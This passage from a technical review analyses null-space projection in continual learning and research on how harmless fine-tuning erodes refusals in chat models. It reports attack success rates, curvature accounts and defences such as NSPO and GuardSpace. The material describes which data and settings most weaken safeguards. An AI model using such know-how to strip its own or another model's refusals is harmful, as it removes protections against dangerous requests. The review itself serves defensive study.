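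In the low-rate runs, the first task trained at 0.01 and only the later tasks used the lower rate. According to the description of the experiment, the number of epochs (passes through the data) was the same at both rates, but the list of settings gives 15 for the slow runs and 5 for the fast ones. Either way, a learning rate a thousand times smaller reduced the distance by less than a factor of seven. The assumption restricts the distance, which the step size controls only indirectly.

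The low rate was also an easier test because there was less forgetting to prevent. After five tasks, the old losses had risen by an average of 0.48 at the low rate and 3.09 at the high rate.

The Taylor predictions also became less reliable with distance, and the linear term was the least accurate. Used alone, it was off by 0.43 at the low rate and 2.33 at the high rate. Both errors are larger than the average rise in the old loss, so predicting no forgetting would have been more accurate. At the high rate, the quadratic term alone was slightly more accurate than the two terms together.

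At the low learning rate, the left-hand side of the condition, averaged over tasks, was 0.27 for plain SGD, 0.004 for GPM and 0.0001 for OGD. By this local measure, OGD came closer to null forgetting than GPM, but it still failed at the larger distance. A small value of $\Delta^\top H\Delta$ is therefore weak evidence that a method will limit forgetting over a longer run.

#### Larger networks

Lanzillotta and colleagues could not compute full Hessians for bigger models, so they looked for the edge of the reliable region by comparing changes in loss. They moved a trained network along a top Hessian eigenvector, then the same distance in random directions. Close to the solution, the eigenvector direction was much steeper. Beyond a certain radius, it was no different from a random one, so knowing the sensitive subspace at the solution no longer helps. The radius was stable across tasks and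 random seeds, and it grew with network size, which is mildly encouraging for large models.

They also tried the Hessian projection on a ResNet-18 (a convolutional image network, here with about half a million parameters) and a Vision Transformer with 12 million. They kept only the top 10 or 20 eigenvectors for each task and used a low learning rate of 0.001. The figures below show the average accuracy lost on old tasks, in percentage points.

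| Network and benchmark | Plain SGD | 10 directions | 20 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 (5 tasks) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 (20 tasks) | 29 | 22 | 16 |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 (5 tasks) | 3.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 (20 tasks) | 25 | 16 | 11 |

The spread between runs was large, typically 11 to 14 points on CIFAR-100. Still, using only 20 of 12 million directions per task more than halved the transformer's forgetting. A small sensitive subspace seems to exist, at least near the solution.

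On CIFAR-100, this protection lowered the transformer's accuracy on the task it had just learned from 48% to 37%, and the ResNet's from 51% to 42%. The networks may have forgotten less partly because they had learned less to begin with, although plain SGD still had the lowest average accuracy over all tasks. These larger experiments did not include OGD or GPM.

### Local and global methods

Continual learning methods more widely can also be divided into those that fail as the parameters move away from an old task's solution and those that don't. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Global Continual Learning*, treat every method as an approximation to the old tasks' losses. They call an approximation local if it uses information about the network at the old task's solution, and global if it doesn't depend on that solution. A local method works only while the parameters stay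 in the region where all its approximations are accurate.

OGD is local because it stores gradients taken at the old solution. Experience replay, which mixes a random sample of old examples into the new training data, is global because those examples remain valid wherever the parameters go. GPM is harder to classify. Its exact version doesn't require the parameters to stay within a particular region, but it stores layer inputs from the old solution, which would seem to make it local by definition.

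Local methods are predicted to forget more at higher learning rates. OGD did forget least at the lowest rate on all three benchmarks. On a sequence of 20 rotated MNIST tasks, its forgetting rose from 16 points at a rate of 0.001 to 30 at 0.1. For global methods, Lanzillotta and colleagues report no consistent relationship across the benchmarks. But on rotated MNIST, replay also forgot more as the rate rose, from 2.6 points to 9.1, so a higher rate evidently increases forgetting in other ways too.

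A cleaner test changed only how iCaRL chooses which old examples to store. iCaRL normally chooses them after training to match the network's average internal features for each class, so the choice depends on the learned solution. With this selection, forgetting was higher at high learning rates than at low ones, but the difference nearly vanished when iCaRL chose the examples at random.

### From small networks to language models

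OGD in its original form requires too much storage for language models. Each stored gradient is as long as the parameter vector, so storing 200 of them for a model with a billion parameters takes 200 billion numbers per task. Bennani and colleagues already had to shrink their image networks for this reason. GPM needs much less storage. For a layer that receives vectors of length 4,096, a complete basis has about 17 million entries, no matter how many tasks it covers. This difference in storage is probably why null-space training of language models builds on layer inputs.

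Language models are also usually trained with a different optimiser, Adam. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained the networks in the Rotated-MNIST test with plain SGD, which does not change the direction of a projected gradient. Hu and colleagues found that Adam can undo the projection in language models.

Even exact GPM would lose its guarantee this way, because $\Delta W h$ is generally nonzero once Adam has rescaled the entries of $\Delta W$. In principle, a simple fix is to project the finished update, after Adam's rescaling and any weight decay. The induction then holds as before, because it doesn't assume anything about how the update was computed.

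## Harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and many users then fine-tune those models for narrower jobs. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that this fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that it answers unsafely, rose from 6% to 75%.

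This is puzzling because a random update to $n$ parameters should have only about $d/n$ of its squared length in a sensitive subspace of $d$ dimensions. Springer and colleagues use this share to estimate that a random move of length $\eta$ raises the protected loss by $\eta^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)/2n$ on average, where $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues. If a model with a billion parameters has 1,000 directions with curvature 100 and is flat in all the others, a random move of length 1 raises the loss by 0.00005 on average, while a move of the same length along a sensitive direction raises it by 50.

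Random weight changes are an inefficient way to remove refusals. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, added random noise to a chat model's weights. Refusals vanished at a standard deviation of 0.004, while general usefulness declined only slowly. In a model with seven billion parameters, noise of that size moves the weights a distance of about 330. Their fine-tuned models lost refusals after moving at most about 6. If both figures are ordinary Euclidean distances, fine-tuning does similar damage in about a fiftieth of the distance, so it must move the weights in sensitive directions far more than random noise does.

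Harmless fine-tuning could weaken refusals in two ways. The fine-tuning gradient may have a sizeable component in the sensitive subspace from the first step, in which case the displacement there grows in proportion to time and the damage in proportion to time squared. Or the gradient may start out orthogonal to that subspace, and curvature coupling may cause the damage later.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

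Springer and colleagues argue for curvature. They measure a protected behaviour, such as refusing, by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers. Let $\theta^*$ be the aligned model's parameters, $F$ the Fisher matrix for the behaviour at $\theta^*$, and $P$ the projection onto the top $d$ eigenvectors of $F$. Write $g$ for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and $\nabla g$ for its Hessian, both at $\theta^*$. The Alignment Instability Condition (AIC) has three parts:

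- **Low-rank sensitivity:** the top $d$ eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the fine-tuning gradient barely touches the sensitive subspace, so that $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$.
- **Curvature coupling:** $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\, g\| \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

$F^{1/2}$ is the matrix whose square is $F$. It stretches each direction by the square root of its curvature, so $\tfrac12\|F^{1/2}\Delta\|^2$ is the second-order loss from a displacement $\Delta$. The vector $\nabla g\,g$ describes how the gradient changes along the path, so $\gamma$ measures how strongly the path bends towards directions in which $F$ has high curvature.

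The quartic law then follows in three steps.

1. Take the second-order expansion of the gradient flow, $\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\nabla g\, g + O(t^3)$.
2. Apply $F^{1/2}P$ to both sides. Initial orthogonality keeps the first term below $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon t$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$, and curvature coupling makes the second at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2$. Hence $$\|F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\| \ge \tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon t - O(t^3).$$
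3. Square this length and halve it to get the loss. Once the $t^2$ term dominates, the loss is at least about $\tfrac18\gamma^2t^4$.

The displacement grows with the square of time and the damage with the fourth power, as in the two-parameter example. Springer and colleagues state the law for the damage as $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$. But their formal $\gamma$ already includes the curvature, through $F^{1/2}$, so the extra $\lambda$ counts it twice. Their proof also includes a factor of $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$ that is missing from their statement of the theorem.

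### The limits of the theorem

The loss of alignment that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only for a model and a dataset that meet the AIC, which requires, among other things, that the path bend towards the sensitive subspace. Whether harmless datasets usually meet the AIC is an empirical question, and they did not measure $\gamma$ for any model because they think the second-order calculation would take too much compute.

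That seems too pessimistic. The full Hessian of a large model is too big to store, but $\gamma$ requires only the product $\nabla g\,g$. To approximate it, one can compute the gradient at two points separated by a small step $\epsilon g$ and divide the difference by $\epsilon$. The length of the result, weighted by $F$, then follows from averaging its squared dot products with the gradients of sampled answers to safety prompts. This takes a few hundred gradients, much less computation than a training run.

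The theorem's lower bound also holds only for a short time $t_0$, whose length is unspecified. The bound as stated is positive only after $t = 2\varepsilon/\gamma$, or $2\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon/\gamma$ with the factor from the proof. Before then, the small first-order overlap could cancel the effect of the bending. If $t_0$ is earlier than this, the theorem gives no positive lower bound.

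The remainder in the second-order formula for the loss is a bigger problem. It can be as large as a constant times the cube of the displacement, and the displacement is proportional to $t$. The proof therefore gives a lower bound of the form $\tfrac18\gamma^2t^4 - Ct^3$, which is negative for $0 < t < 8C/\gamma^2$. This bound doesn't establish the quartic growth stated in the corollary for all times up to $t_0$.

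Rotation of the sensitive subspace can cancel the drift, so a sharper estimate of the remainder would not make the general claim true. The two-parameter example with a turning sensitive direction and the sign of $c$ reversed meets all three parts of the AIC, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. The quartic law predicts damage of 2.0 by $t=2$, but the actual damage is 0.0002. An appendix by Springer and colleagues accounts for rotation by subtracting a term $\rho t^2$ from the drift, where $\rho$ increases with the speed of rotation, so there is no guarantee if $\rho$ exceeds $\gamma/2$. In the main text they describe the effect of rotation as "only constant-factor and lower-order corrections", but here the constant factor can be zero.

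The theorem also assumes that the aligned model is already optimal for the protected behaviour, so its gradient for that behaviour is zero. The weaker assumption in the appendix still requires a zero gradient. But a real chat model that answers 6% of harmful requests has room to improve, and some fine-tuning does improve it. The theorem further assumes plain gradient flow without projection, so it does not apply to a method that corrects every step.

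A follow-up by Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, including Springer, describes the approach as a "local geometric framework". "Local" is accurate because the result shows how an initially orthogonal path can start to do damage, but not how much damage a complete training run will do.

### Seven datasets on two models

In their experiments, Springer and colleagues first checked for low-rank sensitivity. The eigenvalues of their estimated Fisher matrices fell off steeply in every layer and every type of weight matrix. But typical Hessians also have this shape, so the steep decline does not show that safety is unusual.

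They then fine-tuned two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. Three were ordinary: SamSum (summaries of conversations), 100 random Alpaca examples, and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Three were "seemingly benign": 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected because training on them weakens refusals, and two sets of bad advice, on finance and medicine. The seventh, Pure Bad, consists of harmful requests with compliant answers. Another language model scored each fine-tuned model's replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

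They trained each model in two ways, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA freezes them and, for each weight matrix, trains a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to that matrix.

| Dataset | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA | Qwen3, full | Qwen3, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| SamSum | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
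| Alpaca, random 100 | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| GSM8K, random 100 | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, selected 100 | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Pure Bad | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

Two of the LoRA runs on LLaMA did not make the model more harmful, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning did. The harmfulness score was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after training on either SamSum or GSM8K. Harmless data did much more damage to Qwen, where GSM8K alone raised the score to 3.4 or above. However, the learning rate for Qwen was twice that for LLaMA, so the difference may not be due to architecture alone.

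To link harm to geometry, they computed an overlap score, $z^\top F z$. Here $z$ is the change in a weight matrix, $\Delta W$, randomly compressed to a shorter vector, and $F$ is the Fisher matrix in the same compressed space. The score is twice the second-order estimate of the damage. With full fine-tuning, Pure Bad and the two sets of bad advice scored much higher than the ordinary datasets.

The score uses the finished weight change, so it cannot be used to screen a dataset before fine-tuning, which is the use Springer and colleagues propose. After fine-tuning, it can indicate damage without a safety test. It does not show how the weights changed along the way, since a path that ran straight into the sensitive subspace could have the same score as one that curved into it.

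The score's failures also pose a problem for the theory. Of the seven datasets, only the selected Alpaca examples looked harmless but were known to be dangerous. The score did not clearly separate them from the ordinary datasets, although on LLaMA they did about as much damage as bad medical advice. It succeeded mainly where a person could have guessed the answer by reading the data. For LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make a Fisher matrix computed before fine-tuning less relevant.

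Neither the main text nor the appendix tests the exponent of 4, because the experiments compare models at the end of training. A test would need the loss at many points during training. The sudden collapses in refusal that other researchers have reported are weak evidence for an exponent of 4. A model switches from refusing to complying when compliance becomes the more likely answer, so the attack success rate can jump while the loss grows smoothly, whether as $t^2$ or as $t^4$.

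*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* measures Taylor terms during training in a related case. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Pythia-70M on a narrow dataset, then trained it again on its original kind of data. The protected behaviour is the fine-tuned skill, which the later training erodes. At each step, they split the change in the fine-tuning loss into its first-order and second-order terms. The second-order term became more important when narrow data had made up a larger share of the fine-tuning mix. Curvature can evidently matter in a real run, but this term comes from the curvature of the protected loss, whereas curvature coupling comes from the curvature of the loss being minimised.

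### Gradient conflict

An older explanation, gradient conflict, does not depend on curvature. It holds that some harmless examples have gradients that oppose those of safety training, so learning from them directly undoes the training to refuse. If so, the two sets of gradients are not orthogonal at the start, and the damage begins with the first step.

Two papers report evidence of such conflict. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, that gradients for useful tasks spread over a much larger one, and that the two are often negatively correlated. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradient from the user's data and the safety gradient have a negative dot product in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. This count is weak evidence by itself, because two random vectors in a high-dimensional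 space have a negative dot product half of the time, and it is nearly always tiny.

Guo and colleagues tested whether damage depends on the most conflicting examples. They ranked Alpaca examples by gradient conflict, using two published measures, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from the bottom of each ranking or on 100 random ones. They did this with the original chat model and with two versions that had extra safety training and refused every request in the benchmark. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning, in per cent.

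| Starting model | Before | Random examples | Low conflict, first measure | Low conflict, second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 safety examples | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Choosing examples with little conflict usually lowered the attack success rate, by 9 to 29 points, but raised it in one case, and the rate never ended below 52%. Guo and colleagues report, without giving figures, that high-conflict subsets did comparable damage. They conclude that conflict affects the severity of the collapse but is not necessary for it.

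This is good evidence against the idea that a few outliers do all the harm, but it does not rule out first-order overlap. The ranking is relative, so even the lowest-ranked examples may have a sizeable component in the sensitive subspace. Nearly every Alpaca example teaches a model to answer the instruction it is given, so all of them may push the model in the same direction. Many small components in one direction add up quickly, as the arithmetic of leaks showed.

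The results in *DataShield* (2026) fit this reading. They indicate that harmless fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general but leaves its perception of harm intact. If so, the damaging component is part of what the model learns from the data, and filtering out the worst examples can reduce it but not eliminate it.

#### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

The estimate of $d/n$ also depends on the assumption that the sensitive directions are unrelated to the new task. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. For each weight matrix, they extracted the main directions of the change that alignment had produced. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers and measured how much of each new update lay in those directions.

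The share of the updates that lay in the main alignment directions rose in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for random subspaces, so by this measure the updates were no different from random ones. But keeping only the part of the mathematics update in the alignment directions preserved more of the new skill than keeping an equally large part in random directions. Keeping only the part of the harmful updates in those directions likewise preserved more of their harmfulness. Any change in the alignment directions therefore seems to have a large effect on behaviour.

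Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the alignment directions from the resulting weight update. The model became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. This weakens the premise behind initial orthogonality, that a useful task can avoid the sensitive subspace if its subject is unrelated to safety. It does not refute low-rank sensitivity, because the main directions of a weight change need not be the top eigenvectors of a Fisher matrix.

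The choice of direction can even reverse the conclusion. In *AsFT*, the direction is the difference in weights between an aligned model and an unaligned one. Changes orthogonal to it quickly damaged safety, while changes along it largely preserved safety. Safety is evidently not most fragile in the direction that alignment moved the weights, so there is no particular reason to expect an update orthogonal to that direction to be safe.

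### Curvature before and after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues offer a different geometric account. They estimated Fisher matrices for refusals from 100 harmful requests, and for a comparison skill from 100 science questions in the SciQ dataset. On the baseline model, the largest eigenvalue accounted for 0.491 of the measured curvature for refusals and 0.271 for science. The gap was wider near the output, with shares of 0.718 and 0.223 in one of the last layers. These results support low-rank sensitivity by comparing refusals with another skill, which Springer and colleagues did not do for their steep spectra.

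Part of the difference may arise because refusals resemble one another far more than answers to science questions do, which should make their gradients more similar too. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradient from a single refusal example closely matches the main directions from a whole batch.

Safety training on 10,000 examples reduced the largest curvature eigenvalue for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then reduced curvature further in the middle layers, but in the last layer it raised the curvature of one weight matrix, the down-projection of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), 11.2-fold. In a parallel experiment with science questions, the curvature of the same matrix rose only 1.2-fold.

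Guo and colleagues conclude that a narrow pathway near the output turns the model's recognition of harm into a refusal. Harmless fine-tuning makes that pathway sharp again and disrupts it, but the model still recognizes harm.

The size of these changes warrants some caution because the estimates use the empirical Fisher matrix, which averages products of gradients at given target answers, here refusals, instead of at answers sampled from the model. These gradients shrink when the model learns the targets well. If a model can only refuse or comply, and training raises the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.99, the squared gradient with respect to the refusal's score falls a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, while the true Fisher value falls only about ninefold, from 0.09 to 0.0099.

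The 100 harmful requests came from the safety-training set, which the aligned model had just learned. Some of the flattening may therefore reflect a good fit to that data, and some of the later sharpening may result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it. The contrast between layers is harder to explain this way, since a uniform change in gradient size would affect all layers alike.

#### Refusals that remain recoverable

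Evidence from inside the models supports the claim that some of their tendency to refuse survives fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues applied the model's final readout to its intermediate layers to see which next words each layer favoured. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher.

They also copied the aligned model's internal state into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing. A high figure is expected here because only a normalisation and the output matrix come after the final layer, so copying its state reproduces most of the aligned model's output almost by construction. The weaker effect of copying earlier layers is better evidence that late computation matters.

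Refusals were also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and after 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Without any change to the weights, starting each answer with a fixed apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256. Steep curvature would help explain why recovery takes so little data, because a short move back along a sensitive direction has as large an effect as the short move that weakened refusals.

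*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also reports that fine-tuning does not erase safety, but it finds that fine-tuned models preserve the geometry of their loss on harmful content. That finding is hard to reconcile with an 11-fold rise in curvature, even if the rise occurs mainly in one layer. The two results may describe different things, since Guo and colleagues computed the curvature for refusals.

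### Training settings

If high curvature makes refusals fragile, methods that limit the size of weight changes or look for flat regions should help. Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss. The table gives attack success rates (%) after training on Alpaca.

| Model and rate before | Examples | Full | LoRA | ASAM |
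|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, original (6.2) | 100 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 63.3 |
| | 5,000 | 71.2 | 44.8 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1, 10,000 safety examples (0) | 100 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 42.1 |
| | 5,000 | 67.6 | 31.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5, original (7.3) | 100 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 32.7 |
| | 5,000 | 57.9 | 9.1 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 10,000 safety examples (0) | 100 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 24.5 |
| | 5,000 | 57.6 | 16.7 | 34.2 |

ASAM and LoRA both protected less well with 5,000 examples than with 100. At 5,000, ASAM had little or no advantage over full fine-tuning on the original chat models. LoRA's protection weakened more gradually and remained far better than full fine-tuning's, especially on Qwen. With 100 examples, LoRA left the original models slightly safer than before fine-tuning.

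Full fine-tuning in these experiments also damaged the models' general abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%, the original Llama model fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000. By then it had lost nearly all the ability the exam measures, so a high attack success rate is weak evidence about safety in particular. Qwen fell by less than five points after 100 examples.

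The learning rate was 0.00005, the highest of three that Kim and colleagues had tried on an earlier Llama model. In their experiments, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, gave an attack success rate of 16.0%. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut this to 4.6%, with no loss of usefulness. On the newer Qwen2.5-3B, the same approach cut the rate from 63% to 13%, so careful settings reduced the damage but did not remove it.

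Fine-tuning on some harmless data barely weakened refusals. After fine-tuning on 50,000 examples from the ORCA dataset, the attack success rate was 0.19%, compared with 18.5% after a similar number of Alpaca examples. This is difficult to reconcile with a claim that fine-tuning inevitably erodes safety. The AIC could be consistent with this result if $\gamma$ is very small for ORCA, but nobody has checked whether it is.

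Kim and colleagues found less damage at low learning rates, even when they gave those runs more passes through the data so that they learned about as much. In gradient flow, the learning rate would make no difference, because smaller steps follow the same curve and arrive at the same damage. The extra harm at high learning rates presumably comes from the finite size of the steps, noise between batches or the optimiser, none of which the quartic law includes.

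### Agreement and conflict between the two accounts

Springer et al. and Guo et al. agree that the curvature for refusals lies mostly in a few directions, and that training can disturb those directions without any harmful examples. In both groups' experiments on Llama models, LoRA with ordinary data did much less damage than full fine-tuning.

Springer and colleagues disagree with Guo and colleagues about when the model's curvature is high. Springer and colleagues consider the aligned model fragile from the outset and predict damage proportional to its curvature at that point. According to Guo and colleagues, safety training has just reduced that curvature about a hundredfold, which would reduce the predicted damage by the same factor. The curvature would have to grow during fine-tuning to explain the collapse, but the theorem weights all damage by the Fisher matrix at the start of fine-tuning.

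Flatness also did not reliably protect the models. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the Qwen model trained on 10,000 safety examples was slightly less safe than the original Qwen. Either the flattening is partly an artefact of the estimate, or curvature at the starting point poorly predicts what happens even 25 updates later.

They also locate the fragility in different places. Guo and colleagues find the sharpening in the MLPs of the last layers. Springer and colleagues find a similar spectrum in every layer, and their overlap scores are generally highest for the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights between words. The two groups used different models and measured different quantities, so both findings could be correct, in which case a defence that protected only one site would leave the other exposed.

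Separating curvature coupling from first-order overlap would require following the weights into the sensitive subspace step by step, which neither group did. With the settings of Guo and colleagues, most of the damage occurs within the first 100 examples, or only 25 updates. In one model aligned by a different method, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 67.0% after 100 examples and was just 67.9% after 5,000. Any quartic phase would therefore have to fall within the first few dozen updates. Recording the refusal loss after each of these updates would take little compute. If the learning rate is constant and the steps are small, a log-log plot of that loss against time should have a slope near 2 for first-order overlap and near 4 for curvature coupling.

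## Null-space projection in safety training

Springer and colleagues argue that null-space projection gives refusals only "temporary protection" from the damage done by fine-tuning, because curvature later bends training back into the sensitive subspace. They cite two methods from late 2025. Null-Space constrained Policy Optimization (NSPO) protects a model's general abilities during safety training, and GuardSpace protects refusals while a user fine-tunes the model for a task. Like GPM, both build their projections from the inputs to each layer rather than from loss gradients.

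### Protecting abilities with NSPO

Safety training often makes a model worse at mathematics, coding or following instructions, a loss known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to avoid this loss.

1. Run the original model on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code. For each weight matrix $W$, record the input vector at every token (a word or piece of a word) as a column of a matrix $K$.
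2. Compute $KK^\top$ and its eigenvectors. This matrix is much smaller than $K$ but has the same null space, because $xKK^\top = 0$ implies $\|xK\|^2 = xKK^\top x^\top = 0$.
3. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at most 0.0005, make them the columns of $\hat U$, and form the projector $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$. It stays the same throughout training.
4. For each safety prompt, sample a group of answers, score them with the safety classifier Llama-Guard-4-12B, and compute a gradient that favours answers scoring above the group's average.
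5. Multiply that gradient by $P$ on the right and update $W$.

Step 4 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO normally includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, but NSPO drops the penalty and relies on the projection instead.

The paper formally proves only that projection never lengthens the gradient and that a small enough step along the projected gradient does not make the safety objective worse. Its claim about abilities rests on a separate calculation, $(W - \eta GP)K = WK$, where $G$ is the gradient. This calculation is exact for steps of any size, but it covers only a single layer, plain gradient descent and a $P$ that maps every column of $K$ to zero.

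Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 11,000 samples from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They compared NSPO with eight other methods on seven safety benchmarks and seven tests of ability. The table shows some of the results. DPO-S trains on pairs of safer and less safe answers, and BFPO trains on labels for both safety and helpfulness. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores are attack success rates (%), so lower is better.

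| Model | Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MMLU | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | none | 7.5 | 34.2 | 63.8 | 96.2 | 75.4 |
| | DPO-S | 5.7 | 14.8 | 57.8 | 93.6 | 62.6 |
| | BFPO | 4.2 | 29.7 | 64.0 | 97.2 | 78.3 |
| | NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 63.6 | 93.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | none | 13.8 | 41.9 | 71.7 | 94.4 | 81.7 |
| | DPO-S | 18.3 | 40.9 | 71.4 | 94.5 | 80.7 |
| | BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 71.7 | 95.2 | 83.9 |
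| | NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 71.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 |

NSPO made both models much safer with little loss of ability. The largest loss was 2.9 points, on AlpacaEval with Llama. GSM8K is a slightly easy test for NSPO because the mathematics examples used to build the projector come from the same dataset.

These methods differ in many ways besides the projection, so an ablation is more informative. GRPO without the KL penalty made the models safe but damaged their abilities. Adding the penalty preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety gain. NSPO largely avoided both problems, which is good evidence that the projection helps.

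The training was short. A typical experiment took four hours and an NSPO step took 85 to 102 seconds, so a run had roughly 140 to 170 steps. Using the full dataset instead of 40% made almost no difference, but Niu and colleagues suggest that by then the models had little left to learn from the reward. If so, the gradients were weak, and the longer run isn't much of a test of whether protection lasts.

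### Protecting refusals with GuardSpace

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents GuardSpace, a method for LoRA, which trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. GuardSpace sets their initial values and restricts the effect of their product.

1. Feed 520 harmful prompts to the aligned model, record each layer's inputs in a matrix $X$, and compute $C = XX^\top$.
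2. Split $WC$ into its singular components. The large ones matter most for the layer's response to harmful prompts. Take the 128 smallest, multiply them by $C^{-1}$ to undo the weighting, and use them as the starting values of $B$ and $A$.
3. From another 520 harmful prompts, build a projector $P$ onto the null space of their inputs, as in NSPO.
4. Freeze $W' = W - BAP$, so that the layer $W' + BAP$ initially equals $W$.
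5. Fine-tune $A$ and $B$ on the user's task, with the layer computing $(W' + BAP)x$ throughout.

If $x$ is one of the inputs used to build the projector and $Px$ is exactly zero, the layer's output is $Wx$ for any values of $A$ and $B$. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) state this as a lemma in the conference version of *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*. Like the calculation for NSPO, it does not require small steps, and it does not cover other prompts.

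In the main experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sort news by topic (AGNEWS) or solve GSM8K problems. Each training set had 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. A classifier flagged unsafe replies to new harmful prompts. Averaged over the three tasks, 2.4% of replies were unsafe both before fine-tuning and after GuardSpace, compared with 40.5% after ordinary LoRA and 8.1% after AsFT, the best of the seven baselines. The conference version gives an average of 2.7% for GuardSpace. On GSM8K, GuardSpace also kept the rate to about 3% with Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT, compared with 30% and 50% respectively after LoRA.

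GuardSpace had slightly higher average task accuracy than AsFT, but their adapter setups weren't matched. GuardSpace's adapters started from 128 components, whereas the LoRA-based baselines used rank 8 on only two types of attention matrix.

The benefit depended heavily on harmful training data. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies after fine-tuning Llama on GSM8K with different shares of harmful examples.

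| Harmful share | LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 56.0 | 36.0 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 40.8 | 20.8 | 2.4 |

LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data did only modest damage, and GuardSpace was no better than AsFT in that setting. Most of the harm that GuardSpace prevented therefore came from examples that directly train the model to comply. Such examples test a defence severely, but they provide little evidence about the slow, indirect damage that curvature coupling theory describes.

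Nearly all of the safety benefit came from the projector. With the full method, 3.6% of replies were unsafe, compared with 5.2% without the special starting point and 52.0% without the projector. Judging by the scores, the test probably used 250 prompts, so the difference between 3.6% and 5.2% would be only four replies.

### Why curvature coupling cannot undo a fixed projection

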